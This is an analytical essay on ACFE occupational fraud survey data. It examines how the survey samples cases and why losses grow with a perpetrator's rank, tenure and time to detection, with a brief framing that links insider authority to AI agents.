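# How losses from occupational fraud grow with authority, tenure and time to detection, and what this implies for AI agents

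## What occupational fraud is and how the main survey measures it

Occupational fraud is fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. The usual definition comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, and covers any use of a job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. A cashier who pockets a customer's payment commits occupational fraud, and so does a finance director who transfers company money to his own account. An outside hacker who steals the same money does not, because he doesn't work for the company, and neither does a clerk who accidentally pays an invoice twice, because he didn't intend to.

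Every two years the ACFE publishes the Report to the Nations, a survey of fraud cases that certified examiners have investigated. The ACFE believes it is the largest study of the subject. The 14th edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Losses were larger when the perpetrator had more authority, had served longer or had gone undetected for longer. This pattern may also be relevant to AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through tools and accounts, such as sending payments or changing records, with limited human involvement in each step. An agent with wide authority over an organisation's money has powers like those of a trusted insider, and the cases show what insiders have taken from their employers. How reliable this evidence is depends on how the ACFE collected and compiled it.

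### Three categories of fraud

The ACFE sorts cases using a classification called the Fraud Tree. According to the ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), the classification was based on patterns in the cases collected for the first edition and has changed little since. It has three main branches. Asset misappropriation is the theft or misuse of the employer's assets. Corruption is the abuse of one's influence over a business transaction, in breach of one's duty to the employer, for direct or indirect gain. Financial statement fraud is the deliberate misstatement or omission of material information in the accounts.

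| Category | Everyday example | Share of cases, 2026 | Median loss, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset misappropriation | An employee sets up a shell company and bills the employer for work nobody did | 90% | $100,000 |
| Corruption | A buyer takes a kickback from a supplier and awards it the contract | 45% | $150,000 |
| Financial statement fraud | A manager books sales that never took place | 6% | $1,000,000 |

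The shares add up to 141% because one case can fall into two or three categories. The ACFE found asset misappropriation alone in 53% of cases, corruption alone in 8% and financial statement fraud alone in 1%. Another 33% combined misappropriation with corruption, as when a buyer approves a supplier's padded invoices and takes a cut. The remaining 5% combined financial statement fraud with one or both of the others. A mixed case counts toward the median of each category it belongs to, and four-fifths of the corruption cases also involved misappropriation. The gap between the $100,000 and $150,000 medians is therefore a poor guide to what bribery costs on its own.

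The ACFE divides asset misappropriation into nine kinds, from false refunds and voided sales at a cash register (median loss $14,000) to tampering with cheques and electronic payments ($114,000). The two most common kinds are the theft of noncash assets such as inventory or customer data, at 23% of all cases, and false billing, at 21%.

The million-dollar median for financial statement fraud measures the gross misstatement, the amount by which the accounts depart from the truth. The ACFE asks examiners for this amount and records it as the loss because false accounts harm many parties at once and examiners can rarely estimate the direct loss. A company that books $1 million of fictitious sales therefore has a loss of $1 million in the data even if no money has left it. Recording misstatements as losses inflates the figures for any group of perpetrators among whom false accounts are common.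 They are most common in executive and upper management, where they occurred in 20% of cases.

### How the ACFE collects its cases

Joseph Wells, the ACFE's founder, directed the first study, *Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (1996), which took two and a half years. It drew on 2,608 examiners, whose cases came mostly from the preceding ten years and involved losses totalling $15 billion. Every certified examiner had to submit a case for that study. A second edition followed in 2002 with 663 cases, and the survey has appeared every two years since 2004. The 2010 edition was the first to include cases from outside the United States. Each edition collects new cases from whoever responds, so the series consists of separate samples and does not follow the same organisations over time.

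For the 2026 edition, the ACFE ran an online survey from July to September 2025. It asked each examiner to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024 and answer questions about the perpetrator, the victim organisation, the method and the outcome. A case counted only if the perpetrator worked for the victim, the investigation fell within the period and was complete, and the examiner was reasonably sure who had done it. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, a little under a quarter. For the 2016 edition, the ACFE also published the number of examiners it had invited. Those 41,788 invitations yielded 2,410 usable responses, a rate of about 6%.

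In 2026, 59% of respondents were in-house examiners, 22% worked for professional services firms and 17% for law enforcement agencies. They had a median of 12 years in the field. Each case in the data is described by a single investigator, who reports the amount lost, how long the fraud lasted and the perpetrator's rank (employee, manager, or owner/executive). In the 49% of cases where several people colluded, tenure and department refer to the person the examiner considered the main perpetrator. The ACFE excludes blank and "don't know" answers separately for each question, so the number of cases varies from table to table. The loss figures for the three ranks, for example, are based on 2,016 cases.

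### What the selection does to the sample

The ACFE survey asks examiners for their largest case, so its median loss overstates the loss in an ordinary investigated fraud, probably by a wide margin. Let F(x) be the share of all investigated frauds that cost at most x, and suppose that an examiner's caseload is a random draw of n such frauds. The largest of them costs at most x with probability F(x)^n. The median largest case therefore lies where F(x) = 0.5^(1/n), which is the 87th percentile of all investigated frauds for an examiner with five cases and the 97th for one with twenty. Of the survey's participants, 41% had investigated five fraud cases or fewer in the previous two years and 29% more than twenty. The percentiles are only an illustration, because real caseloads are not random draws and some of those cases will have been frauds by outsiders, but the direction of the bias is hard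 to dispute.

The other conditions narrow the sample further. They exclude frauds that nobody found and frauds that were found but never traced to a culprit. The second group probably includes some of the better concealed frauds. Investigations still open in September 2025 had to wait for a later edition, which may make the largest and most complicated cases less likely to appear and so bias the sample slightly in the other direction.

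The mix of regions and industries among the cases follows the ACFE's membership. The United States and Canada account for 43% of the 2026 cases with a known region, and banking and financial services accounts for more cases than any other industry. The ACFE warned in 2016 that its regional counts largely reflect where its members are and should not be taken to show where fraud is more likely. Most of the victim organisations also had some means of catching fraud, and 80% had an internal audit department when the fraud took place.

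More fundamentally, the survey has no denominator for calculating rates of fraud. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds in the 2026 edition, while managers and employees committed 41% each. Turning these shares into rates would require knowing how many people, honest ones included, worked at each level of the organisations. The owners' and executives' share would be four times what their numbers warrant if they made up 4% of the workforce, but exactly proportionate if they made up 16%. The ACFE does not collect these counts, and organisations without a fraud never enter the data. Nobody can therefore work out from the survey how common occupational fraud is, or how likely a given executive is to commit it. Its loss figures cover only frauds that someone detected and solved and that an examiner then chose to report.

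### The estimate that fraud costs 5% of revenue

The ACFE also estimates that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. This figure is the median answer to a question separate from the case data, in which examiners give their best estimate, from experience, of the share of revenue a typical organisation loses in a year. The ACFE conceded in 2016 that the figure rests solely on the opinions of its respondents. It argued that nobody can obtain data on losses from undetected fraud, so thousands of experienced examiners probably know as much about the subject as anyone. It also cited a review by Jim Gee and Mark Button of fraud-cost calculations from various organisations, which found an average of 5.6%.

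The estimated share of revenue lost to fraud has hardly changed. In 1996 the ACFE put it at about 6%. It was 5% in 2012, according to Accounting Today's *Organizations Lose 5 Percent of Revenues to Fraud* (2012), and 5% again in 2016, in the ACFE's *Report to the Nations 2022* (2022), and in 2026. Between 2016 and 2026 the median loss per case fell from $150,000 to $104,000. The two figures need not move together, but a round number that stays the same for so long looks more like a convention among fraud examiners than a measurement. The estimate's scope has also changed. The 1996 figure covered fraud by an organisation's own employees, whereas the 2014 survey asked about all types of fraud, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

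Where figures for known losses exist, they are lower than the 5% estimate. For *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025), by the ACFE and the Anti-Fraud Collaboration, employees and board members of listed companies reported their own company's revenue and its known losses from all kinds of fraud. The median loss was 1.07% of revenue for 2023 and 1.06% for 2024. Respondents also estimated total losses at a typical listed company, including undetected ones, and their median estimate was 2.5%. Board and audit committee members put the figure at 2%, employees at 3%, and outsiders such as consultants and auditors at 4%, which suggests that such estimates depend a good deal on who gives them. These results do not refute the 5% estimate, because known losses are only a lower bound, and the study had just 396 usable responses from one type of organisation.

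The ACFE then applies the 5% to gross world product, which was $110.98 trillion in 2024, and estimates that more than $5.5 trillion is lost to fraud worldwide. But the 5% is an opinion about losses as a share of revenue, and gross world product measures value added. The combined revenue of all organisations is much larger because it also includes what they sell to one another.

### Medians, quartiles and winsorized means

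Losses vary so widely between cases that the mean is much higher than the median. In the 2026 data, a quarter of cases cost $22,000 or less (the 25th percentile), half cost $104,000 or less (the median) and three quarters cost $600,000 or less (the 75th percentile). The mean is $1,457,000, fourteen times the median and more than twice the 75th percentile, because a minority of very large cases raises it. One fraud in five cost at least $1 million. In a hypothetical set of five frauds costing $20,000, $50,000, $100,000, $600,000 and $10 million, the median is $100,000 and the mean is about $2.2 million.

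The ACFE prefers to use the median loss to describe a typical fraud, and the median is the better choice for that purpose. But an organisation estimating what fraud will cost it over many years needs the mean, because total losses equal the mean loss times the number of cases.

Before calculating the mean, the ACFE winsorizes the losses by giving every case in the top 2.5% the value of the 97.5th percentile and every case in the bottom 2.5% the value of the 2.5th percentile. With 2,402 cases, this changes about 60 at each end. It does not change the medians or quartiles. The procedure normalises the amounts and prevents readers from recognising individual cases, but it also hides the largest losses, which matters for estimating the worst an insider could do. In 2016 the ACFE changed only 1% of cases at each end, so that year's mean of $2.7 million is not comparable with the 2026 figure.

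### The loss rate

The loss rate of a fraud is the amount lost divided by the number of months it ran before detection. The ACFE calls this velocity and publishes it for groups of cases. For each type of scheme, it has evidently divided the median loss by the median duration. Financial statement fraud has a median loss of $1,000,000 and a median duration of 24 months, which gives the published rate of $41,700 a month. The same calculation gives $12,500 a month for corruption ($150,000 over 12 months) and $6,400 a month for billing schemes ($90,000 over 14 months). It also reproduces the published rates by rank and by number of perpetrators.

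For the survey as a whole, dividing the median loss of $104,000 by the median duration of 12 months gives about $8,700 a month, but the ACFE reports $9,400. The ACFE probably calculated a rate for each case and then took the median of those rates. For example, suppose three frauds cost $16,000 over 2 months, $60,000 over 20 months and $200,000 over 10 months. Their rates are $8,000, $3,000 and $20,000 a month, so the median rate is $8,000. Dividing the median loss of $60,000 by the median duration of 10 months gives $6,000 a month instead. Neither method is wrong, but the overall figure should not be used as a benchmark for the rates of particular groups.

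Both figures are averages over the life of a fraud. The ACFE describes its $9,400 as the additional loss for each month a fraud continues, but that would be true only if frauds caused losses at a steady rate from start to finish.

### Figures that disagree

Some of the numbers in the 2026 edition contradict one another. For frauds detected through notification by law enforcement, a chart gives a median loss of $890,000, but the statistical table a few pages later gives $500,000. The table also gives a median of $138,000 for frauds detected by a tip, which does not appear in the chart. The cases in the table add up to only 1,044, so the ACFE may have drawn it from a different subset.

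Other discrepancies look like misprints. Perpetrators in manufacturing and production departments caused a median loss of $200,000 according to one table and $20,000 according to another. The second table also gives a 25th percentile of $28,000, but a 25th percentile cannot exceed the median. Banking has the same error, with a 25th percentile of $115,000 and a median of $100,000. Private companies lost a median of $140,000 according to the text and $120,000 according to the table. The two figures are $50,000 and $52,000 for staff-level employees, and $36,000 and $35,000 for expense fraud.

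Examiners also seem to report losses in round numbers. The survey covers 18 anti-fraud controls, and for nine of them the median loss at organisations that had the control is exactly $100,000. With so many round answers, a few cases can shift a median from $100,000 to $110,000 or $125,000, and the statistical tables give no margins of error. The ACFE's statement that small businesses suffer the highest median losses is based on $126,000 for organisations with fewer than 100 employees against $123,000 for those with 10,000 or more, a difference far too small to mean anything in data of this kind. The gap between owners or executives and staff-level employees is more than ninefold, which is too large for such shifts to explain.

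## Why frauds by managers and executives cost more

In the 2026 data, the median fraud by an owner or executive cost 9.5 times as much as the median fraud by a staff-level employee. It also lasted nearly three times as long and caused losses more than three times as fast. Frauds by managers fell in between on all three measures.

| Rank | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss rate per month |
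|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner/executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Another 2% of perpetrators held some other position, and their frauds caused a median loss of $245,000. The ACFE describes a correlation between rank and loss but does not test what causes it. Executives may have access to more of the organisation's assets, and they have power over many of the people who would notice a theft. They may also commit costlier kinds of fraud, or override controls that would stop other employees. The plausibility of each explanation depends partly on what makes up the gap and whether it appears in other samples.

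### Rate and duration

Since the loss rate for each rank is its median loss divided by its median duration, the gap in losses between two ranks equals the gap in rates multiplied by the gap in durations. For owners and executives compared with employees:

$475,000 / $50,000 = 9.5 ≈ 3.3 × 2.9

Here 3.3 is the ratio of the loss rates and 2.9 is the ratio of the durations (23 months to 8). Because the two ratios multiply, logarithms are the natural way to split the gap into shares. The loss rate accounts for ln 3.3 / ln 9.5, or about 53%, and duration for the other 47%.

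The split is less even for each step up in rank. The ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), the previous edition, has the figures needed to repeat the calculation.

| Comparison | Edition | Ratio of losses | Ratio of rates | Ratio of durations | Share due to duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to employee | 2024 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 72% |
| Manager to employee | 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 61% |
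| Owner/executive to manager | 2024 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Owner/executive to manager | 2026 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 37% |
| Owner/executive to employee | 2024 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 52% |
| Owner/executive to employee | 2026 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 47% |

In both editions, managers' frauds cost more than employees' mainly because they lasted longer, while executives' frauds cost more than managers' mainly because executives took more each month. The editions used separate samples, which strengthens the finding, though two editions are still limited evidence.

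The split is an accounting identity, so it would hold whatever the reason for the gap and can't show what caused it. The median loss and the median duration also usually come from different cases. Nor does the split predict how much money earlier detection would save. At $20,700 a month, an executive's fraud that ended after 8 months would cost about $165,000, but only if such frauds caused losses at a steady rate and the short ones were otherwise like the long ones. The monthly loss and the duration may also share a cause. A finance director who can approve large payments alone can take more each month, and the same authority may mean that nobody checks what he has approved, so the fraud lasts longer.

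### How far the ranks overlap

Losses vary a great deal within each rank, which the medians don't show. The ACFE also publishes quartiles and winsorized means, in a table that lists the employees' median as $52,000 rather than $50,000.

| Measure | Employee | Manager | Owner/executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $10,000 | $30,000 | $96,000 |
| Median | $52,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| 75th percentile | $305,000 | $564,000 | $3,200,000 |
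| Mean | $890,000 | $1,183,000 | $4,198,000 |
| Number of cases | 838 | 845 | 333 |

Many employees caused larger losses than many executives. A quarter of employees' frauds cost $305,000 or more, while a quarter of owners' and executives' frauds cost $96,000 or less. As a rough estimate, if losses at each rank follow a lognormal distribution (meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve) that matches these quartiles, a randomly chosen fraud by an owner or executive would cost more than a randomly chosen fraud by an employee about 73% of the time.

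Losses caused by executives are 9.6 times those caused by employees at the 25th percentile, 9.1 times at the median and 10.5 times at the 75th percentile. Because the ratio is similar across this range, a small group of unusual executives is unlikely to explain the difference in medians. The means differ only 4.7-fold because some employees also cause very large losses, which greatly raise the employee average.

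Multiplying each mean by the number of cases gives an approximate total for each rank. Owners and executives committed about 17% of these 2,016 frauds and caused about 44% of the losses. Employees committed 42% of the frauds and caused 24% of the losses. An organisation that looked only at the number of cases would underestimate the risk from its most senior people, but managers and employees still caused more than half of the losses.

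### Editions, banks and regions

The ACFE has found the same order of ranks in every edition since 2016, although the size of the gap has varied.

| Edition | Employee | Manager | Owner/executive | Owner/executive to employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $65,000 | $173,000 | $703,000 | 10.8 |
| 2018 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 | 17.0 |
| 2020 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 | 10.0 |
| 2022 | $50,000 | $125,000 | $337,000 | 6.7 |
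| 2024 | $60,000 | $184,000 | $500,000 | 8.3 |
| 2026 | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 | 9.5 |

The median loss stayed between $50,000 and $65,000 for frauds by employees but ranged from $337,000 to $850,000 for frauds by owners and executives. Nearly all the variation in the ratio therefore comes from the top rank, which has the fewest cases and the widest spread of losses. If the 2026 cases were a random sample from the lognormal distributions described above, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be about 6 to 14, which includes the ratio from every edition except 2018. The cases are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the fall in the ratio since 2018 is weak evidence that the gap is narrowing.

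In banking and financial services, the gap is much wider. The median loss in 2026 was $64,000 for employees, $160,000 for managers and $1,400,000 for owners and executives, a 22-fold difference between the lowest and highest ranks. The employee and manager figures are each 28% above the median for the same rank across all industries, while the figure for owners and executives is almost three times as high. This may be because bank executives can often commit large sums through loans and transfers. But owners and executives committed only about 40 of the 439 banking frauds (9%), and the median of such a small and varied group could easily be half or double the true figure. A Carnegie Mellon University study of insider fraud in banks, discussed in a later section, also found larger losses from fraud by managers.

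The regional figures are even less stable. The ACFE gives a median loss for each of the three ranks in each region, and dividing the highest by the lowest gives the largest ratio between any two ranks in that region.

| Region | Lowest and highest median, 2024 | Ratio | Lowest and highest median, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | $61,000 and $300,000 | 4.9 | $50,000 and $528,000 | 10.6 |
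| Sub-Saharan Africa | $41,000 and $597,000 | 14.6 | $78,000 and $135,000 | 1.7 |
| Western Europe | $105,000 and $766,000 | 7.3 | $70,000 and $2,000,000 | 28.6 |
| Asia-Pacific | $60,000 and $1,000,000 | 16.7 | $35,000 and $250,000 | 7.1 |
| Middle East and North Africa | $43,000 and $1,600,000 | 37.2 | $65,000 and $500,000 | 7.7 |
| Southern Asia | $60,000 and $250,000 | 4.2 | $40,000 and $285,000 | 7.1 |
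| Eastern Europe and Western/Central Asia | $100,000 and $400,000 | 4.0 | $45,000 and $309,000 | 6.9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $30,000 and $675,000 | 22.5 | Too few owners/executives | – |

The regional data are consistent with larger losses at higher ranks in most of the world, but they can't show where rank matters most. In the 2026 edition, losses rose steeply with rank in the United States and Canada and hardly at all in Sub-Saharan Africa. In the 2024 edition, the ACFE reported a wide gap between ranks in Sub-Saharan Africa and a much narrower one in the United States and Canada. The smallest rank group in Sub-Saharan Africa, presumably owners and executives, had only about 39 cases in 2024 and 55 in 2026, so a handful of large or small frauds can change its median loss several-fold.

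### Costlier kinds of fraud

Executives commit a different mix of frauds from other staff. The ACFE publishes schemes by department but not by rank, and one of the departments is executive and upper management. Corruption occurred in 66% of that department's cases, against 45% of all cases. Financial statement fraud occurred in 20%, against 6% overall.

Corruption can account for only a small part of the 9.5-fold gap. Its median loss of $150,000 is 1.5 times that of asset misappropriation, a difference far too small to explain the gap even if every executive took bribes and no employee did. Executives' frauds also include many schemes that cause small losses. Expense reimbursement fraud, with a median loss of $36,000, occurred in 29% of the executive department's cases, compared with 13% of all cases. The loss rate for owners and executives, $20,700 a month, is higher than the rate for every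 type of scheme except financial statement fraud. This suggests that executives take more than other staff even when they use the same methods, although only a breakdown by both rank and scheme could confirm it.

Financial statement fraud is a more serious complication because its recorded loss is the gross misstatement in the accounts, not the money taken. It also has the highest loss rate and the longest median duration of any type of scheme. Executives' larger share of these frauds therefore raises their figures for loss, rate and duration, even if they steal no more than anyone else.

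The published figures allow a rough limit on how much frauds involving false accounts raise the executives' median. Suppose that 20% of all frauds by owners and executives involved false accounts, as in the executive department, and that every one of them cost more than the group's median. Without these cases, the new median would be the 40th percentile of the original distribution. This lies between the 25th percentile of $96,000 and the median of $475,000, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts it at about $250,000, which is still five times the employees' median.

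A more extreme assumption gives a similar answer. If owners and executives had committed all 101 of the survey's financial statement frauds with a known loss, these cases would make up 30% of the group's frauds, and excluding them would lower its median loss to about $180,000. The gap between ranks would then be three- to fourfold. Financial statement fraud could therefore explain much of the difference in medians, but not all of it. The banking figures also suggest this, because financial statement fraud was slightly rarer in banking (4% of cases) than elsewhere, yet the gap between ranks was wider.

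The effect on the mean is probably much larger. The 101 financial statement frauds had a mean recorded loss of $13.9 million, against $1.2 million for asset misappropriation. If the financial statement frauds in the executive department were of average size for their category, they would account for about 70% of that department's total recorded losses. This estimate is rough, because winsorizing affects the means and executives' misstatements may not be typical. But much of the $4.2 million mean loss for owners and executives may never have been stolen, so it may overstate how much an executive could steal.

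### Wider access to assets

An executive can usually approve larger payments than a clerk, sign contracts and move money between accounts. This wider access would explain why executives cause losses faster. That faster rate accounts for most of the difference in losses between executives and managers.

The differences between departments fit this explanation. Perpetrators in finance caused a median loss of $200,000 and those in accounting $164,000, compared with about $50,000 in customer service and in facilities and maintenance. People in finance and accounting can reach payments and records that a receptionist or a caretaker cannot. The comparison is only a rough test, because each department contains people of different ranks.

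Executives also use a wider range of methods. A single case can involve several of the 11 types of scheme in the ACFE's breakdown by department, so adding up a department's percentages gives its average number of types per case. The average is 2.3 for executive and upper management, 1.8 for accounting and 1.2 for customer service. Someone who can approve invoices, claim expenses, alter the payroll and influence contracts has more ways to steal. But longer frauds may also have more time to spread from one method to another, and we can't tell from these figures whether access or time matters more.

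An employer's total assets seem to matter little for the size of a typical fraud and somewhat more for a large one. The median loss was $100,000 at organisations with revenue below $50 million and $145,000 at those with $1 billion or more. The 75th percentile rose more, from $444,000 to $1,000,000. The amount a person can reach from their own position may still matter a great deal, because a clerk at a multinational may control no more money than a clerk at a small firm. Weaker controls at small organisations may also offset their smaller assets.

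The survey doesn't directly measure access, such as how much each perpetrator could approve, and rank is a coarse substitute. "Owner/executive" covers both the owner of a five-person shop and the chief executive of a multinational, whose powers have little in common. Within this group, the median loss was $500,000 for men and $200,000 for women, whereas among employees it was $55,000 for men and $50,000 for women. One possible reason is that the women in the top group ran smaller organisations or held less powerful positions, but the ACFE doesn't report enough about them to check.

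### Power over the people who would notice

Most of the extra loss from managers, and about half of the extra loss from executives, comes from their frauds lasting longer. Their power over potential witnesses might explain this. Access alone doesn't, because larger thefts should be easier to notice. Tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds in 2026, and employees gave 55% of the tips. An employee can report a colleague to their manager, but to report the manager they must go over the manager's head or use a hotline, and they may fear losing their job. When whistleblowers reported outside a formal mechanism, they most often told their direct supervisor (32%), which doesn't help if the supervisor is committing the fraud.

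Two findings give this explanation some indirect support. Bullying or intimidation by the perpetrator was one of the four warning signs associated with the longest frauds, and cases with this sign had a median duration of at least 18 months, compared with 12 months for all cases. The ACFE also found that the median loss from frauds by owners was no more than $225,000 where employees or managers had received fraud awareness training, compared with $500,000 where they had not. This difference is what one would expect if trained staff are more willing or able to report their superiors.

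But training may not be the cause. Only about a quarter of organisations with fewer than 100 employees train their staff, compared with about three-quarters of larger ones, and larger organisations have more of every other control. The overall median for owners and executives, $475,000, is close to the figure for organisations without training, so most of these frauds probably took place in such organisations. The comparison may therefore be between small firms under a dominant owner and larger firms with a board and auditors.

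Collusion is a related possible explanation, since an executive can recruit or pressure subordinates. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for those by one person. But in 2026 the median duration was 12 months regardless of how many people took part. Collusion might therefore help explain why executives take more each month, but it cannot explain why their frauds last longer.

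Organisations may also be less likely to investigate small frauds when executives commit them. A company might call in an examiner when a clerk steals $5,000 but treat the same amount on a director's expense claim as a misunderstanding. Small frauds by executives would then rarely reach the survey, which would overstate how large and long executives' frauds typically are. The 25th percentile loss was $96,000 for owners and executives, against $10,000 for employees. Under-investigation could explain this gap, but so could executives simply stealing more. We cannot tell which from the survey because it includes only cases that someone investigated.

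Rank tends to rise with age and years of service, and older and longer-serving perpetrators also caused larger losses. The regression results in a later section give a better estimate of how much of the gap is due to rank alone.

### Override and tone at the top

Override means using one's position to bypass an existing control, as when a director orders a payment without the required second signature. The ACFE asked examiners to name the main internal control weakness that contributed to each fraud, and they chose override in 19% or 20% of cases at every rank. In the 2024 edition, the share was between 18% and 21%. One would expect a much higher share among executives, since override is the most obvious way for authority to lead to larger losses. The most common answer at every rank in both editions was a lack of controls.

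Examiners blamed a poor tone at the top, meaning that an organisation's leaders set a bad example or tolerate misconduct, for 20% of frauds by owners and executives. They blamed it for 7% of all frauds, which implies only 4% or 5% of frauds by other perpetrators. For frauds by employees and managers, examiners' third most common answer was a lack of management review.

These results count against a simple version of the override explanation, in which executives cause larger losses because they bypass controls more often, but they don't show that override is unimportant. Examiners could choose only one main weakness, and when a chief executive ignores the rules, an examiner might reasonably blame either override or the tone at the top. Together, these two answers account for 40% of frauds by owners and executives. A lack of controls can also result from authority, since executives often decide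 which controls an organisation has. For example, an owner who never required a second signature on payments can make fraudulent ones without having to override that control.

The percentages are also shares of cases, not of money lost. A warehouse worker who borrows a supervisor's password to release stock and a chief executive who forces through an acquisition both override a control, but the acquisition puts far more money at risk. Overrides could therefore be equally common at every rank and still cause much larger losses at the top. Testing this would require loss figures broken down by both rank and type of control weakness, which the ACFE does not publish.

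### What happens to the perpetrators

Authority also affects what happens after detection. In the 2026 cases, organisations dismissed 75% of employees, 68% of managers and 52% of owners and executives. They imposed no internal punishment on 12% of owners and executives, compared with 2% of both managers and employees. The ACFE found almost the same difference in 2024, when organisations dismissed 77% of employees and 53% of owners and executives, and imposed no internal punishment on 3% of employees and 11% of owners and executives.

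Doubt about who committed the fraud is unlikely to explain the difference, because the survey includes only completed investigations that identified a perpetrator. If executives can often avoid punishment even after being identified, they may well be able to delay or prevent investigations too, which would fit the longer duration of their frauds. Expecting a milder punishment might also make some executives more willing to steal, but the survey has no data on what perpetrators expected.

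The lower dismissal rate may have causes other than leniency. Some perpetrators resign, settle or leave before the investigation ends. Executives may do so more often because their contracts are expensive to break or because the organisation fears publicity, but the ACFE reports these outcomes for all perpetrators together, not by rank. A business also usually can't dismiss its owner. Because the ACFE puts owners and executives in a single group, its figures don't show how often an organisation chose to spare a senior perpetrator and how often nobody had the power to remove one.

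## Why long-serving staff cause larger losses

Losses also rise with length of service, though less steeply than with rank. In the 2026 data, people who had worked for the victim organisation for more than ten years caused a median loss of $200,000, four times the median for those in their first year.

| Tenure | Share of cases, 2026 | Median loss, 2026 | 75th percentile, 2026 | Mean loss, 2026 | Median loss, 2024 |
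|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | $50,000 | $240,000 | $674,000 | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 | $494,000 | $1,042,000 | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 | $984,000 | $1,870,000 | $200,000 |
| Over 10 years | 21% | $200,000 | $1,100,000 | $2,380,000 | $250,000 |

The median loss for the longest-serving group was five times that for the shortest-serving group in 2024. In the 2018 edition it was six times as large, with medians of $241,000 and $40,000, according to the ACFE's *Fraud at the Top* (2018). The medians for the two shorter-serving groups have been $50,000 and $100,000 in every edition since 2020, so only the medians for people with more than five years of service have changed since then. One infographic in the 2024 edition shows $137,000 for six to ten years instead of $200,000, probably because the ACFE forgot to update the 2022 figure.

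People with over ten years of service accounted for 21% of cases but about 34% of all losses, estimated by multiplying the 2026 mean losses by the number of cases. But tenure is a weak guide to the size of any one fraud. A quarter of first-year perpetrators caused losses of $240,000 or more, which is above the median for the longest-serving group. If losses are lognormally distributed, as assumed earlier for ranks, a randomly chosen fraud by someone with over ten years of service would cost more than one by someone in their first year about 65% of the time. The same comparison between executives and employees gave 73%.

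Long-serving staff may have risen to posts with more authority. They may know where the controls are weak, and colleagues who trust them may check their work less carefully. They have also had more time to commit fraud, since someone hired eight months ago cannot have run a three-year fraud.

### Promotion

The ACFE's *2004 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* attributed the effect of tenure to promotion and trust. The ACFE later tested the promotion explanation by comparing people of the same rank. Its *2020 Report to the Nations* split perpetrators at five years of service. *Occupational Fraud 2022*, which has a special feature on tenure, compared people with five years or less to those with more than ten.

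| Rank | 5 years or less, 2020 | 6 years or more, 2020 | Ratio | 5 years or less, 2022 | Over 10 years, 2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | $100,000 | 2.0 | $36,000 | $127,000 | 3.5 |
| Manager | $100,000 | $164,000 | 1.6 | $100,000 | $240,000 | 2.4 |
| Owner/executive | $470,000 | $700,000 | 1.5 | $280,000 | $616,000 | 2.2 |
| All ranks | $100,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 | $90,000 | $250,000 | 2.8 |

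If promotion explained the whole gap, the ratios within each rank would be close to 1. In the 2020 data, their geometric mean is 1.7, compared with a ratio of 2.0 for all ranks together. In the 2022 data, the figures are 2.7 and 2.8. Promotion therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, although we can't calculate exactly how much from medians. A later section covers regressions that adjust for rank.

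Three ranks can't capture every promotion, however. "Manager" covers both a new team leader and a regional director with 20 years of service, and the director can probably approve far larger payments. A clerk can also gradually take over the supplier accounts without changing rank. Some of the gap within ranks may therefore come from greater authority.

### Longer frauds at almost the same monthly rate

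The 2022 feature also gives durations. The median fraud lasted 10 months among people with five years of service or less and 24 months among those with more than ten. Dividing the median losses by these durations gives about $9,000 a month for the first group and $10,400 for the second. The gap in losses then splits into a ratio of rates and a ratio of durations, as it did for rank:

$250,000 / $90,000 = 2.8 ≈ 1.2 × 2.4

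Long-serving perpetrators took slightly more each month than newer staff and continued for more than twice as long. On a logarithmic scale, the longer duration accounts for about 86% of the gap in losses, compared with only about half of the gap between owners or executives and employees. This is further evidence against promotion as the main cause, because access to larger sums should raise the monthly rate, as it seems to do for executives. The 86% figure is imprecise because it is calculated from the medians of a single edition.

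Lack of time could produce this pattern by itself. The median fraud in the survey lasts 12 months, so about half of all frauds run for at least as long as a first-year employee has worked for the organisation. A simple model shows how much this limit might explain. Suppose that every fraud has the same chance of discovery each month, whoever commits it, and that half would come to light within 24 months. Suppose also that a fraud is equally likely to begin at any point in a person's service. If the perpetrator has served t months when the fraud comes to light, the probability of each possible duration d is proportional to

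0.5^(d/24), for d between 0 and t

The median duration is then 5.5 months for someone with one year of service, 13.5 months for someone with three years and about 23 months for someone with ten. For a group spread evenly over their first five years, it is about 9 months, close to the actual figure of 10 months. The time limit could therefore explain the whole difference in duration, even if nobody became better at fraud or more trusted with experience.

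This weakens the ACFE's interpretation. In 2020 the ACFE concluded from comparing staff of the same rank that people get better at defrauding an organisation as they gain experience, and in 2022 it called fraud a skill. But at every rank, new staff have had less time to commit fraud than long-serving staff, so comparing people of the same rank does not remove the effect of time. A better test would compare long-serving and recent staff whose frauds lasted equally long, but the ACFE has not published that comparison.

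The model depends on whether examiners measure tenure at the start of a fraud or at its discovery. The ACFE asks how long the person had worked for the organisation when the fraud occurred, which could mean either for a fraud that lasted years. If most examiners count only up to the start, tenure no longer limits how long a fraud can have lasted, because a new employee's fraud could run for a decade and still count as a first-year case.

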